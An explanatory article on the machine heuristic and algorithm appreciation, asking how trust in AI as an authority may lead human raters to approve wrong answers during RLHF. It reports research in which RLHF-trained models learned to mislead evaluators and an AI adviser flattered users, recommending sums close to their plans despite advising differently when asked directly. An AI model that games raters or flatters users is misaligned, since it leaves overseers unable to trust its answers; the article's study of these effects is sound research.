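# Trust in AI as an authority and how it affects human raters' approval of wrong answers

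## The machine heuristic, algorithm appreciation and the rating of AI answers

People often assume that an answer is objective and accurate because a computer gave it. This mental shortcut, which communication researchers call the machine heuristic, saves people the work of examining the answer itself. It matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because companies train them partly on the judgments of raters, who are paid or asked to evaluate the models' answers. When raters approve wrong answers, training can push the model towards giving more of them.

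Raters may give a wrong answer credit because an AI wrote it. They may also approve it because it cites experts, lists sources or sounds certain, which tends to make people trust a text whoever wrote it. Distinguishing these influences requires some terms from research on how people judge information and a rough understanding of how ratings are used in training.

### From a cue on the screen to a judgment of credibility

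The standard account of the machine heuristic comes from *The MAIN Model* by the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar (2008), who was writing about young people and websites, well before chatbots. Sundar started from the problem that online readers often cannot tell who the source is. A friend may e-mail them a newsgroup post copied from a newspaper's site, which took the story from a wire report. Readers who cannot weigh each source in such a chain rely on surface signs.

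Sundar's MAIN model describes a fixed sequence. A feature of the technology displays a cue, which he defines as anything in the setting that might trigger a heuristic. The cue calls up a rule the reader already has in memory. Applying the rule gives the reader an impression of some quality, such as objectivity or completeness, and that impression shapes the judgment of credibility. MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, the four groups of features that Sundar thought most likely to carry cues. The machine heuristic belongs under agency, which concerns who or what the reader takes the source to be. Its cue is a sign that a machine is the source, and its rule is that machines are objective and unbiased. As a result, the reader believes the text somewhat more than its content alone would warrant.

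Drawing on earlier work in social psychology, Sundar gives three conditions for a reader to apply the machine heuristic. The reader has to have in mind the cue that the source is a machine, the heuristic has to come readily to memory, and it has to fit the task. This suggests that the credit a rater gives a machine could change over a working day. Someone who has judged AI answers since the morning may have stopped thinking about the source, and someone who has just caught several errors may no longer feel that the heuristic applies.

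Sundar also warns against equating the use of a heuristic with careless reading. A stored rule can produce a snap judgment, but it can also shape a slow, careful one. A rater might start by presuming that an answer is probably right, then check it line by line and explain away whatever does not fit. Readers are often unaware that they are applying a rule and report only that the text seemed credible, so asking raters why they approved an answer will probably miss some of the heuristic's effect.

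Sundar's evidence for the machine heuristic was an experiment he had run with Clifford Nass. Participants read identical online news stories and were told that news editors, other users, the computer or they themselves had selected them. They rated the stories as higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. This result is suggestive, but later writers sometimes draw more from it than it supports. Participants were told only that the computer had selected the stories, not that it had written them. They liked the stories best when they thought other users had picked them. Sundar wrote that the machine heuristic "probably" explained the ratings, but the experiment did not measure it.

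He added that an interface that looks machine-like should trigger the machine heuristic, whereas one with a voice, a personality or other human traits may make users feel that someone is there, which weakens the presumption of objectivity. A chatbot that writes "I think" in fluent conversational prose has traits of both, so it isn't clear that people presume it to be as objective as a calculator.

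More recent work treats the heuristic as a belief that people hold to different degrees. *Machine heuristic* (2024) offers a seven-item questionnaire scale to measure it. It also lists groups of descriptions of machines that make up the belief, including favorable ones such as "expert", "efficient" and "fair" and unfavorable ones such as "rigid" and "superfluous". In research on private information that Penn State reported, people dealt with either a machine or a human travel agent, and which one they got made no difference for those who did not hold the belief.

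Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, found something similar for factual claims. They showed 233 people an accurate or inaccurate tweet from the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and the claim as more accurate. The profile had no significant effect in the full sample. A difference between bot and journalist emerged only among strong believers in the heuristic, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards, and it should be treated with caution because splitting 233 people leaves small groups. The link between belief in the heuristic and credibility is a correlation, and people who trust machines may be more trusting in general. Still, both studies suggest that an average over all raters could hide a sizeable effect that occurs in only some of them.

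### Believing in machines and following their advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, named a pattern in how people use a machine's advice, as distinct from what they believe about machines. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when one thinks it comes from an algorithm than when one thinks it comes from a person, and their experiments mostly found this. Algorithm aversion is the reverse, giving the same advice less weight because an algorithm produced it. Aversion was the older expectation, and Logg and colleagues tentatively trace the first scholarly mention of such distrust to a 1954 work by the psychologist Paul Meehl.

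Researchers measure the belief with a questionnaire. They measure the use of advice through behaviour, for instance by having someone guess a number, showing them an adviser's number and seeing how far they move towards it. The results may not agree. A person may consider a program perfectly objective but keep their own estimate because they know the reasons for it and cannot see the program's. Someone with no particular faith in machines may adopt the program's number because they have no idea of the answer themselves.

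*Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022) reports that, in a study of online recommendations, participants with high trust in machines had a negative attitude towards the recommendations. It suggests that researchers consider algorithm aversion and the machine heuristic together. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a person will accept a machine's output.

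Rating an answer differs from both. A rater may have no opinion before reading and has no estimate to revise. They mark a text as correct or incorrect, or say which of two texts is better. The relevant quantity for raters is default trust, the credit a rater gives an answer for coming from an AI, before judging what it says. The machine heuristic is one possible cause of default trust. Default trust can also be negative, if the rater tends to discount whatever an AI produces. Studies of belief and studies of advice provide only indirect evidence about its size and direction.

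### How ratings train a language model

The usual way of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has four steps.

1. The developer collects questions and samples answers from the model. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, it can give several different answers to the same question.
2. Raters judge the answers. In an absolute rating the rater judges one answer by itself, as correct or incorrect or on a scale from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison the rater says which of two answers to the same question is better.
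3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which lets the developer score far more answers than raters could ever read.
4. The developer trains the language model on the scores. The model answers questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

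Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, the rating that a person with limited time gives it, and the score that the reward model gives it. The developer wants correct answers, but the training in step 4 acts only on the reward model's score. The reward model learns from the ratings and so inherits their weaknesses. If raters favour answers that sound authoritative, the reward model can learn to score authoritative wording highly, and the language model can then learn to produce it, whether or not the answers are right. The main result of Wen and colleagues suggests that this problem occurs in practice, since their human evaluators approved wrong answers more often after RLHF than before it.

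In step 3, the reward model receives text and learns which features of it go with good ratings. A rater's feelings about AI in general can therefore affect the model only by changing how the rater judges particular answers.

### A question about moons

Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the most known moons. One sampled answer is "Jupiter. NASA astronomers agree that no planet has more." Another is "I think it is Saturn." The second answer is correct, though only the first appeals to an authority. NASA's *How Many Moons Does Each Planet Have?* lists 293 moons for Saturn as of June 2026 and 115 for Jupiter as of April 2026.

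A sensible person could make this error. Saturn took the lead only in October 2019, when astronomers announced 20 new moons and brought its total to 82 (Greshko, 2019, *Discovery of 20 new moons gives Saturn a solar system record*). A rater who left school before then may well remember Jupiter as the planet with the most moons. Looking it up might not help. The German space agency's page, DLR's *Saturn's moons and rings*, with an update date of 27 October 2026, ranks Saturn behind Jupiter in number of moons, but the next sentence credits Saturn with 293.

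A rater who approves the answer "Jupiter" may be relying partly on memory. Default trust could also have contributed to the approval if the rater accepts "Jupiter" more readily from an AI than from a person.

The wording could also have raised it. An authority cue is anything in the text that signals expertise or backing, and this answer has several in one sentence: a named institution, a claim that its experts agree, and a tone that expresses no doubt. Sundar describes a stored rule for such cases, that "experts' statements can be trusted", which would also influence a reader who believed a person had written the sentence.

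Default trust and the authority cue might also reinforce each other, raising approval by more than the sum of their separate effects. Sundar allowed for this possibility. His example was a news site run by an algorithm, where the machine heuristic is the overarching one and the smaller cues beside each headline operate within it, perhaps with a different strength than they would have elsewhere. He didn't test this, and thought researchers should first study heuristics one at a time. In the moons example, "NASA astronomers agree" could be a bluff if a stranger wrote it, but a rater who thinks of machines as neutral reporters with no reason to bluff may take the same words from an AI as a faithful summary of what NASA holds. The combined effect could also be smaller than the sum. A rater who already trusts the AI may be swayed little by NASA's backing, and one who knows that language models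 sometimes invent their sources may trust the citation less because an AI supplied it.

The table uses invented numbers to make the distinction exact. It shows the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters mark as correct, for bare and authoritative versions of the wrong answer, under two beliefs raters might hold about who wrote it.

| What raters believe | "Jupiter." | "Jupiter. NASA astronomers agree that no planet has more." |
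|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 20% | 32% |
| An AI wrote it | 28% | 48% |

Default trust adds 8 percentage points to the bare answer (28 − 20). The authority cue adds 12 when raters believe that a person is speaking (32 − 20). If the two effects simply added up, the authoritative answer from an AI would reach 20 + 8 + 12 = 40%. It reaches 48%, so the joint effect is the remaining 8 points, or 48 − 28 − 32 + 20. The size of the joint effect depends on the scale. Adding the effects in log-odds, as many statistical models of yes-or-no judgments do, predicts about 42%, which leaves an excess of about 6 points. A small joint effect can disappear when the scale changes, so researchers who report one should state the scale they used.

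All four cells deliberately use the same wrong claim. Comparing the authoritative "Jupiter" with "I think it is Saturn" would not isolate the effect of any one factor, because the answers differ in whether they are true, what backing they cite and how certain they sound.

Raters normally know that every answer they judge comes from an AI. Wen and colleagues recruited evaluators to judge model outputs, though the evaluators did not know which of two models had written each one. The same study used votes from Chatbot Arena as training data. Users of that website type a question and choose between answers from two models. Ordinary rating data therefore contain only the bottom row of the table.

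In that row the authority cue appears to add 20 points (48 − 28). Twelve of them would have been there with a human author and 8 come from the combination with AI authorship, but the bottom row doesn't show this split. It also doesn't show the 8 points of default trust in the bare answer, because it has no human-written answer for comparison.

The effect of trust also depends on the form of the rating. In an absolute rating, default trust can lead raters to mark both right and wrong answers "correct". In a pairwise comparison, both answers come from an AI, so trust that the rater gives equally to both doesn't affect the choice. The joint effect can still influence it, because it applies only to the answer that mentions NASA. To measure any of these effects, a researcher has to fill in the top row by showing the same answers to people who believe a person wrote them.

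## Measuring how much credit people give to a machine

The false approval rates in the moons table were invented, and to replace them with real ones, a researcher needs a way to measure how much credit people give a machine. Existing instruments measure what people say they believe about machines, what they would confide to one, or how much its advice changes their judgments. These measures may not agree, so it helps to check which one a study used before applying its result to raters.

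### Asking people what they believe

The seven-item scale in *Machine heuristic* is based on three surveys with 1,129 participants in total. The researchers first asked 270 people open-ended questions and drew candidate statements from the replies and from their own analysis of the concept. They then gave the statements to 448 people as closed questions and ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. For example, if nearly everyone who agrees that machines are accurate also agrees that they are unbiased, the analysis treats both replies as signs of one underlying belief. The researchers tested the resulting structure on another 411 people with a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure specified in advance fits new replies. This step matters because an exploratory analysis can find groupings that occur only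 by chance in one sample.

The seven items reflect the belief, so a person who holds it strongly should agree with all of them. The six sets of labels for machines are instead what the researchers call formative, meaning that they make up the belief, much as income and education make up social standing. Two people could therefore hold the belief equally strongly for different reasons, one because machines seem expert and the other because they seem fair. The difference probably matters for factual questions, because a rater who considers a chatbot fair but not expert has little reason to believe what it says about the moons of Jupiter.

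Factor analysis can show that people answer the items consistently, but not that high scorers accept more of what a machine tells them. It is also somewhat unclear what kind of machine people picture when they answer. Someone thinking of a calculator and someone thinking of a chatbot may give the same answer for very different reasons.

### Confiding in a machine

One behavioural approach is to test what people are prepared to tell a machine. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes an experiment in which 160 people used a human or machine chat agent to find and buy a plane ticket. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. After listing flights, the agent asked for credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to give them. They also responded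 to five statements about dealing with machines, which measured how strongly they held the machine heuristic.

Strong believers were considerably more willing to give their card details to the machine than to the human. Non-believers were not, as the theory predicts, because seeing a machine on the screen should trigger a favourable rule about machines only in people who already hold one. But the study measured stated intentions, and people may be more willing to give a card number in a questionnaire than at a real checkout.

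A more basic problem for studying raters is that handing over a card number depends on what people expect the recipient to do with it. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim suggested that people think machines don't gossip and have no designs on their data, but a person can believe that without believing that machines get facts right. *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research in which willingness to confide seems to be separate from belief in competence. Participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI advisers. But the risk of looking foolish in front of a knowledgeable person can stop people from sharing information that person needs, so someone might well confide more in an AI while thinking it knows less.

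### Weight of advice

The standard measure of how far people follow advice is weight of advice, the share of the distance from their first estimate to the advice that they cover:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds. She then sees the advice, 163 pounds, and changes her guess to 152. Her weight of advice is (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 9/20 = 0.45. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 143, and 1 if she had adopted 163. If she had moved the wrong way, to 139, it would have been −0.2. Researchers commonly set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

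The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero. It is also unstable when the two are close. Someone who starts at 162 pounds and moves one pound to match the advice gets the maximum score.

More importantly, the measure ignores whether the advice is correct, so a person who follows terrible advice halfway scores 0.5, the same as one who follows excellent advice halfway. A high weight also doesn't necessarily mean that someone is gullible. When the adviser is another randomly chosen person, averaging the two estimates (a weight of 0.5) is generally the most accurate policy, but people usually move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice.

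### The experiments on algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues used this measure in most of their six experiments. They gave everyone in a task the same advice and varied only its description. In the first three experiments, the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, they could truthfully attribute it to either people or an algorithm. The table shows the average weight of advice under each description and includes a follow-up experiment from the paper's discussion. The last column is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

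| Task | Participants compared | Advice from an algorithm | Advice from people | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Forecast the chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 | about 0.76 |
| Predict how someone would rate a potential date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Guess the weight again, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
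| Follow-up: a visual estimate, with an account of how the advice arose | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

(The paper reports no d for the songs. The figure here follows from its t statistic.)

In the first row, the woman whose first estimate was 143 pounds would raise it to 152 if she thought an algorithm had advised her and to 149 if she thought people had. The three-pound difference is modest, but the effect appeared in every task. Participants' confidence that they were within 10 pounds of the truth also rose more after advice from an algorithm, by about 9 points out of 100, compared with about 4 or 5 after advice from people.

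Logg and colleagues showed the materials for the dating study to 119 researchers and offered them a better chance at a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. Most of the researchers presumably worked in judgment and decision making, since the invitation went out on that field's mailing list. They expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had favoured the algorithm by almost as much.

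Comparing separate groups might hide a preference that a direct choice would reveal, so the experiment in the fourth row included another group of 52 people who chose their adviser. Of these, 39 chose the algorithm.

Logg and colleagues also tested whether people prefer an algorithm's estimate to their own. They asked 403 people to rank a US state by its number of departing air passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing any data on the state, participants chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. Among those whose alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those whose alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm hardly differed between the groups, but people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. This suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own judgment. Participants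 had also read that "thoughtful analysts" with experience in transportation built the model, and this authority cue may account for part of the algorithm's popularity.

The last experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who make forecasts for their jobs more often. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events, among them Britain's formal notice that it would leave the European Union. Overall, people gave more weight to advice from the algorithm (d = 0.29), but the public accounted for this difference. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. People who barely use advice have little room to show a preference between advisers, so this result doesn't establish that experts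 are immune to algorithm appreciation. Expert raters might likewise resist an AI's wrong answers because they stick to their own view, whatever they think of AI.

Algorithm appreciation also doesn't imply excessive trust. In the follow-up, participants read that the human advice was one person's guess and that the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. According to the paper, they should have given the person's advice a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. They gave the person's 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the weight it deserved. Most of the advice in these experiments was good, and in the photograph task it was off by only a pound, so following it made people more accurate. The paper therefore offers little evidence on how people treat an algorithm that is wrong.

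An algorithm is also not quite the same thing as a chatbot. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42% described mathematics or calculation and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Raters who read fluent prose from a language model may not think of the model in these terms.

### Rating an adviser highly and ignoring it

More recent experiments use language models as advisers, and some measure opinion and behaviour in the same people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it by text with another participant, and others had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people,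 including the human advisers.

Participants rated the AI as much more rational than human advisers (an average of 5.82 against 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, d = 0.98) and much more trustworthy (5.64 against 4.35, d = 0.92). These differences are about twice the size of those Logg and colleagues found for the use of advice. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no adviser, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The donation data for the two advisers were about five times as likely if there was no difference as under the alternative that Maier and colleagues tested.

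Their explanation is that the AI and human advisers recommended nearly the same thing. Among advisers who named a sum, AIs suggested £36.70 on average and people suggested £35.90. Equal donations are therefore compatible with unequal weights of advice. If people gave the AI's advice more weight, those who had meant to give nothing would move further up towards £36, and those who had meant to give everything would move further down towards it, so the average could stay the same. Calculating the weights would require a recommended sum for each conversation, but advisers named one in fewer than half.

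The ratings also don't isolate default trust. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. It would probably have been rated somewhat higher even if participants had thought it was human. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, although the main results held when Maier and colleagues analyzed only those people. The questionnaire asked what participants had "expected" of the adviser's judgment, but they answered it after the conversation.

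Investment experiments come closer to measuring use properly. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), reports three by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes with more than 1,250 people. Participants said whether they preferred financial advice from a human or an AI, and most preferred a human. They then made a provisional investment with real money, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could revise the amount. Both kinds of advice changed their investments about equally. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser but used the AI's advice no less.

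Two of these experiments seem to be the ones described in more detail in an earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*. In the first, 138 people made 32 investments each. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), their average preference was 57, a slight lean toward humans, and the average weight of advice was 0.43. A second experiment with 578 people replicated the results. In a conference abstract on the same two studies, Musso (2024) concluded that preferring an adviser and using its advice are independent. That seems a little strong, because people with strong preferences did rely more on the source they preferred. For most people, though, stated preference was a poor predictor of behavior. Kappes and Musso think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular piece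 of advice.

If this also applies to rating, a company could not protect its data by recruiting people who say they distrust AI. But Musso and Kappes did not examine whether the advice was right, so their participants may have been following sensible recommendations.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds. One fund strictly dominated the other, so choosing the worse one was a mistake whatever a participant's attitude to risk. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers who were paid to persuade also influenced choices, but significantly less. Participants followed the chatbot just as much when they learned that a bank with an interest in the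 outcome had provided it.

People gave more weight to an algorithm than to other people in Logg and colleagues' experiments, and about the same weight to both in Musso and Kappes's. In Greubel and colleagues' study, an AI steered people more easily than a person did. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute these results to any one difference, but the most obvious is what the adviser supplied. Logg and colleagues' participants saw only a number, so the advice could differ only in how it was described, while a chatbot that argues for a fund has many chances to be more persuasive than a person. The bare number is therefore better evidence of default trust, but the fund experiment shows more about the harm a wrong answer can do.

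### When agreement passes for objectivity

The machine heuristic is specifically a belief about objectivity. To measure perceived rationality, Maier and colleagues asked participants whether their adviser's judgment was "rational and objective" and whether it would objectively consider all the facts. The AI scored higher than the human advisers, although it was also more flattering. Participants said that the AI agreed with and reassured them more (5.68 against 4.81 out of 7), and in the transcripts 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the participant meant to do, compared with 47% of the humans. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it recommended lower sums, close to what participants had in mind.

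People thus rated the more agreeable adviser as more objective. Among those who talked to the AI, perceived agreement was almost unrelated to perceived rationality (r = 0.11), so noticing that the AI agreed with them apparently did not make them think it was less objective. The machine heuristic might explain this, since people who assume a machine has no reason to flatter them would treat its agreement as independent confirmation. It is equally possible that the AI impressed people by giving more facts and reasons, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

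Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied whether an AI flattered people in two experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, 804 people read an AI's response to a personal dispute in which human readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The response either sided with that person or agreed with the human readers. In the second, another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that was flattering or not. In both, participants rated the flattering AI's responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. Default trust cannot explain the difference, because every participant was dealing with an AI. A trust rating given after reading an answer partly measures how much the person liked the answer, so a researcher who wants to measure default trust should ask about it before showing any answers.

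### Doubts about the concept

Much of the work on the machine heuristic is circular. Researchers observe that people give something more credit when it comes from a machine, then explain this by the heuristic. Sundar and Nass's news experiment followed this pattern. The heuristic explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the effect it is supposed to explain. And since Sundar allows for slow and unconscious use of the heuristic, a long reading time or a person's sincere denial of using it would not be evidence against it.

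It is also unclear whether people are using a shortcut at all, since giving an algorithm more weight in a numerical task may simply be good reasoning. In the photograph experiment, participants who were more comfortable with numbers relied more on the algorithm, but there was no such link for human advice. The correlation was small (r = 0.21) and came from about a hundred people, but it suggests that participants were using judgment rather than responding by reflex.

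A defender of the theory can answer the charge of circularity by measuring the belief separately and using it to predict who will respond to the machine. The airline experiment did this, and only believers behaved as predicted. The defender can also reply that a shortcut may be well founded. It is a shortcut because people apply it without examining the particular case, so the proper test is whether they become worse at spotting errors when they think a machine is responsible.

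This reply leaves two difficulties. Experimenters can assign people to a machine or a human but can't assign them a belief about machines, so people who hold the belief may respond differently for some other reason. It is also unclear whether believing that machines are "expert" and "fair" but also "rigid" and "superfluous" predicts approval of any given answer. An advantage of default trust is that researchers can measure it without deciding whether a heuristic produced it.

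### An instrument for raters

The most direct way to measure this credit in a rating task is to compare approval of wrong answers between raters who think an AI wrote them and raters who think a person did. The raters' task stays the same, and the result is a difference in approval, which is the quantity that matters for training.

Measuring approval by verdicts of correct or incorrect requires many judgments, because each verdict carries little information. A study needs roughly 440 independent judgments per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the 8-point difference in the moons table (28% against 20%). It needs about 90 to have the same chance of detecting an effect on weight of advice as large as the one in the photograph experiment.

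Researchers can adapt weight of advice to questions of fact by asking raters for probabilities. A rater might put the chance that Jupiter has the most known moons at 40%, then raise it to 64% after reading the answer "Jupiter" from an AI. If the answer counts as advice to be 100% sure of the claim, the weight is (64 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.40. Another rater who also started at 40% but thought a person had written the answer might go to 55%, a weight of 0.25. If both mark the answer correct, the difference won't be visible in their verdicts.

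The drawback is that the first question changes the task, since raters do not normally commit to a view before reading. People's choices between an algorithm's estimate and their own suggest that having a view reduces reliance on the machine, so the adapted measure may understate default trust in ordinary rating work. It would be sensible to use it on only some of the questions and take the main result from approvals.

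Researchers can use the belief scale alongside either measure to find out whether a small average effect hides a large one among strong believers. Raters should fill it in before they start judging, preferably on an earlier day, so that its questions about machines don't make them think about the source as they begin.

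## Predicting where people trust AI more than a person and where less

Anyone planning a rating task needs to know whether raters will, by default, trust the AI too much and approve too many wrong answers, or trust it too little and reject too many correct ones.

The subject matter seems to make a difference. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people relied on friends more than on recommender systems when choosing books, films and jokes. People imagining themselves as patients also followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. But with logic problems, people agreed more with an argument if they thought a computer had produced it.

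### Losing confidence after a mistake

Experience can also turn trust into distrust. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants used application data to predict how successful former students had been relative to their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data.

In the first of the five studies, the researchers randomly divided 361 participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third saw both their own predictions and the model's, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten new students.

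In this task, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for human predictions. But people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, and in two studies where participants ranked US states by number of air passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across all five studies, 741 people saw how both the model and the human forecaster performed, and they were among the least likely to choose the model even though it was more accurate for 610 of them.

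The effect varied considerably in size between studies. The paper's test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model in the first study, but only 0.15 in the largest, which had 1,036 participants. Among those in the largest study who expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

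In these experiments, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. This fits the finding by Logg and colleagues that people favored the algorithm in the same airline task when they were shown no errors. The control group in the largest study greatly overestimated the model, expecting it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right when it got only 6. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched it perform. People's confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own mistakes, a difference that was not statistically significant.

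This result may not fully apply to raters, because Dietvorst and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every prediction and raters often get no such feedback. If a rater approves a wrong answer and never finds out, the answer looks like another success for the AI and may increase trust in the next one. Default trust should therefore fall fastest where mistakes are obvious, as when code fails to run, and last longest where raters are least able to catch them.

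### What an average of −0.21 means

Several research teams have tried to determine whether people respond more favourably to AI or to a human by using meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. The negative sign means that people responded less favourably to the AI, and the difference was about a fifth of the typical spread within a group.

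This is a small difference. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, the AI would score about a third of a point lower. If someone drew one rating of the AI and one of the human at random, the AI's would be the higher of the two about 44% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. (This assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.)

Suppose raters approve 20% of wrong answers when they think a person wrote them, their inclination to approve follows a bell curve, and they mark an answer correct when that inclination exceeds some threshold. As a rough estimate, moving the curve down by 0.21 standard deviations would reduce the false approval rate to about 15%. This also assumes that attitudes to AI carry over to verdicts on particular answers, which the experiments on investment advice give some reason to doubt.

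The effects also vary widely around the average, from −2.43 to 1.66 in the data of Zehnle and colleagues. The 95% prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new, similar study should usually fall, is −1.20 to 0.78. Under the assumptions above, this corresponds to a false approval rate between 2% and 47%. Roughly a third of new studies would have a true effect in favour of AI.

Much of this variation comes from combining different kinds of AI and different uses. People responded worst to robots and other AI with a body, and they responded worse to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. Someone's reluctance to board a driverless bus has little bearing on whether they would believe a chatbot's answer to an astronomy question.

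*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found a similar average, −0.15, across 287 effect sizes and more than 119,000 people. The middle half of the effects lay between about −0.43 and 0.26. The two analyses presumably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

Li and colleagues also estimated how each feature of an AI and its task relates to people's response when the other features stay the same. The response was 0.48 standard deviations better when people saw the AI as more capable than humans, and 0.34 worse when the AI carried out actions itself instead of giving advice. Moral questions and sensitive personal data worsened it by 0.20 and 0.23. A chatbot whose answers a rater judges is only advising, which should help it. It is also a general-purpose system, which improved the response by 0.28,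 but it uses human-like language, which worsened the response by 0.38. Adding these numbers up for a particular rating task would be unwise, because only 21 of the 287 effects involved an AI that people saw as more capable, and only 18 involved a human-like one.

Both analyses found that responses have become more favourable over time. Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion approaches zero in the most recent years. The improvement is clearest in judgments of performance and competence, which are closer to what a rater judges than feelings of comfort or liking. They also found smaller effects in more realistic studies. A reasonable first estimate for a rating task today is therefore closer to zero than −0.21, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

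### Capability and personal tailoring

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why results vary instead of just averaging them. They analyzed 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They hypothesized that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires attention to someone's individual circumstances, and that otherwise they prefer a human.

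According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting, because AI is competent at both and the tasks need little personal tailoring. They prefer a human for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films because they want personal tailoring, even though AI does these at least as well as humans. They also prefer a human for running an experiment with human participants, which may need little tailoring, because AI has not yet proved itself competent at it.

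The table shows the average effect for each combination, with eight outliers removed. The 80% prediction interval is the range that should contain the true effect in four out of five new studies of that type.

| Do people see AI as more capable? | Does the task need personal tailoring? | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
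| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The effects have the signs the hypothesis predicts. Under the same rough conversion as before, an effect of 0.27 would raise the false approval rate from 20% to 28%. But the interval in the top row includes zero and corresponds to rates between 16% and 43%, so a task can meet both conditions and still produce no appreciation.

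The simpler rule that people trust machines with logical tasks and humans with emotional ones did not work when Qin and colleagues tested versions of it. When they sorted tasks by the amount of logical reasoning involved, rather than by how capable people think AI is, logical tasks without personal tailoring had an average effect of −0.20. A question's having a logical answer is therefore a poor reason to expect raters to trust an AI with it.

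The hypothesis has some weaknesses as a tool for prediction. Coders, not the participants, judged how capable AI seemed in each of 93 situations and how much tailoring each one needed. The situations also differ in many other ways, so the analysis can't show that changing AI's perceived capability or the need for tailoring would change people's preferences. All the studies that Qin and colleagues included date from 2022 or earlier, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT. Beliefs about what AI can do have presumably changed a great deal since then, especially for writing code and answering questions.

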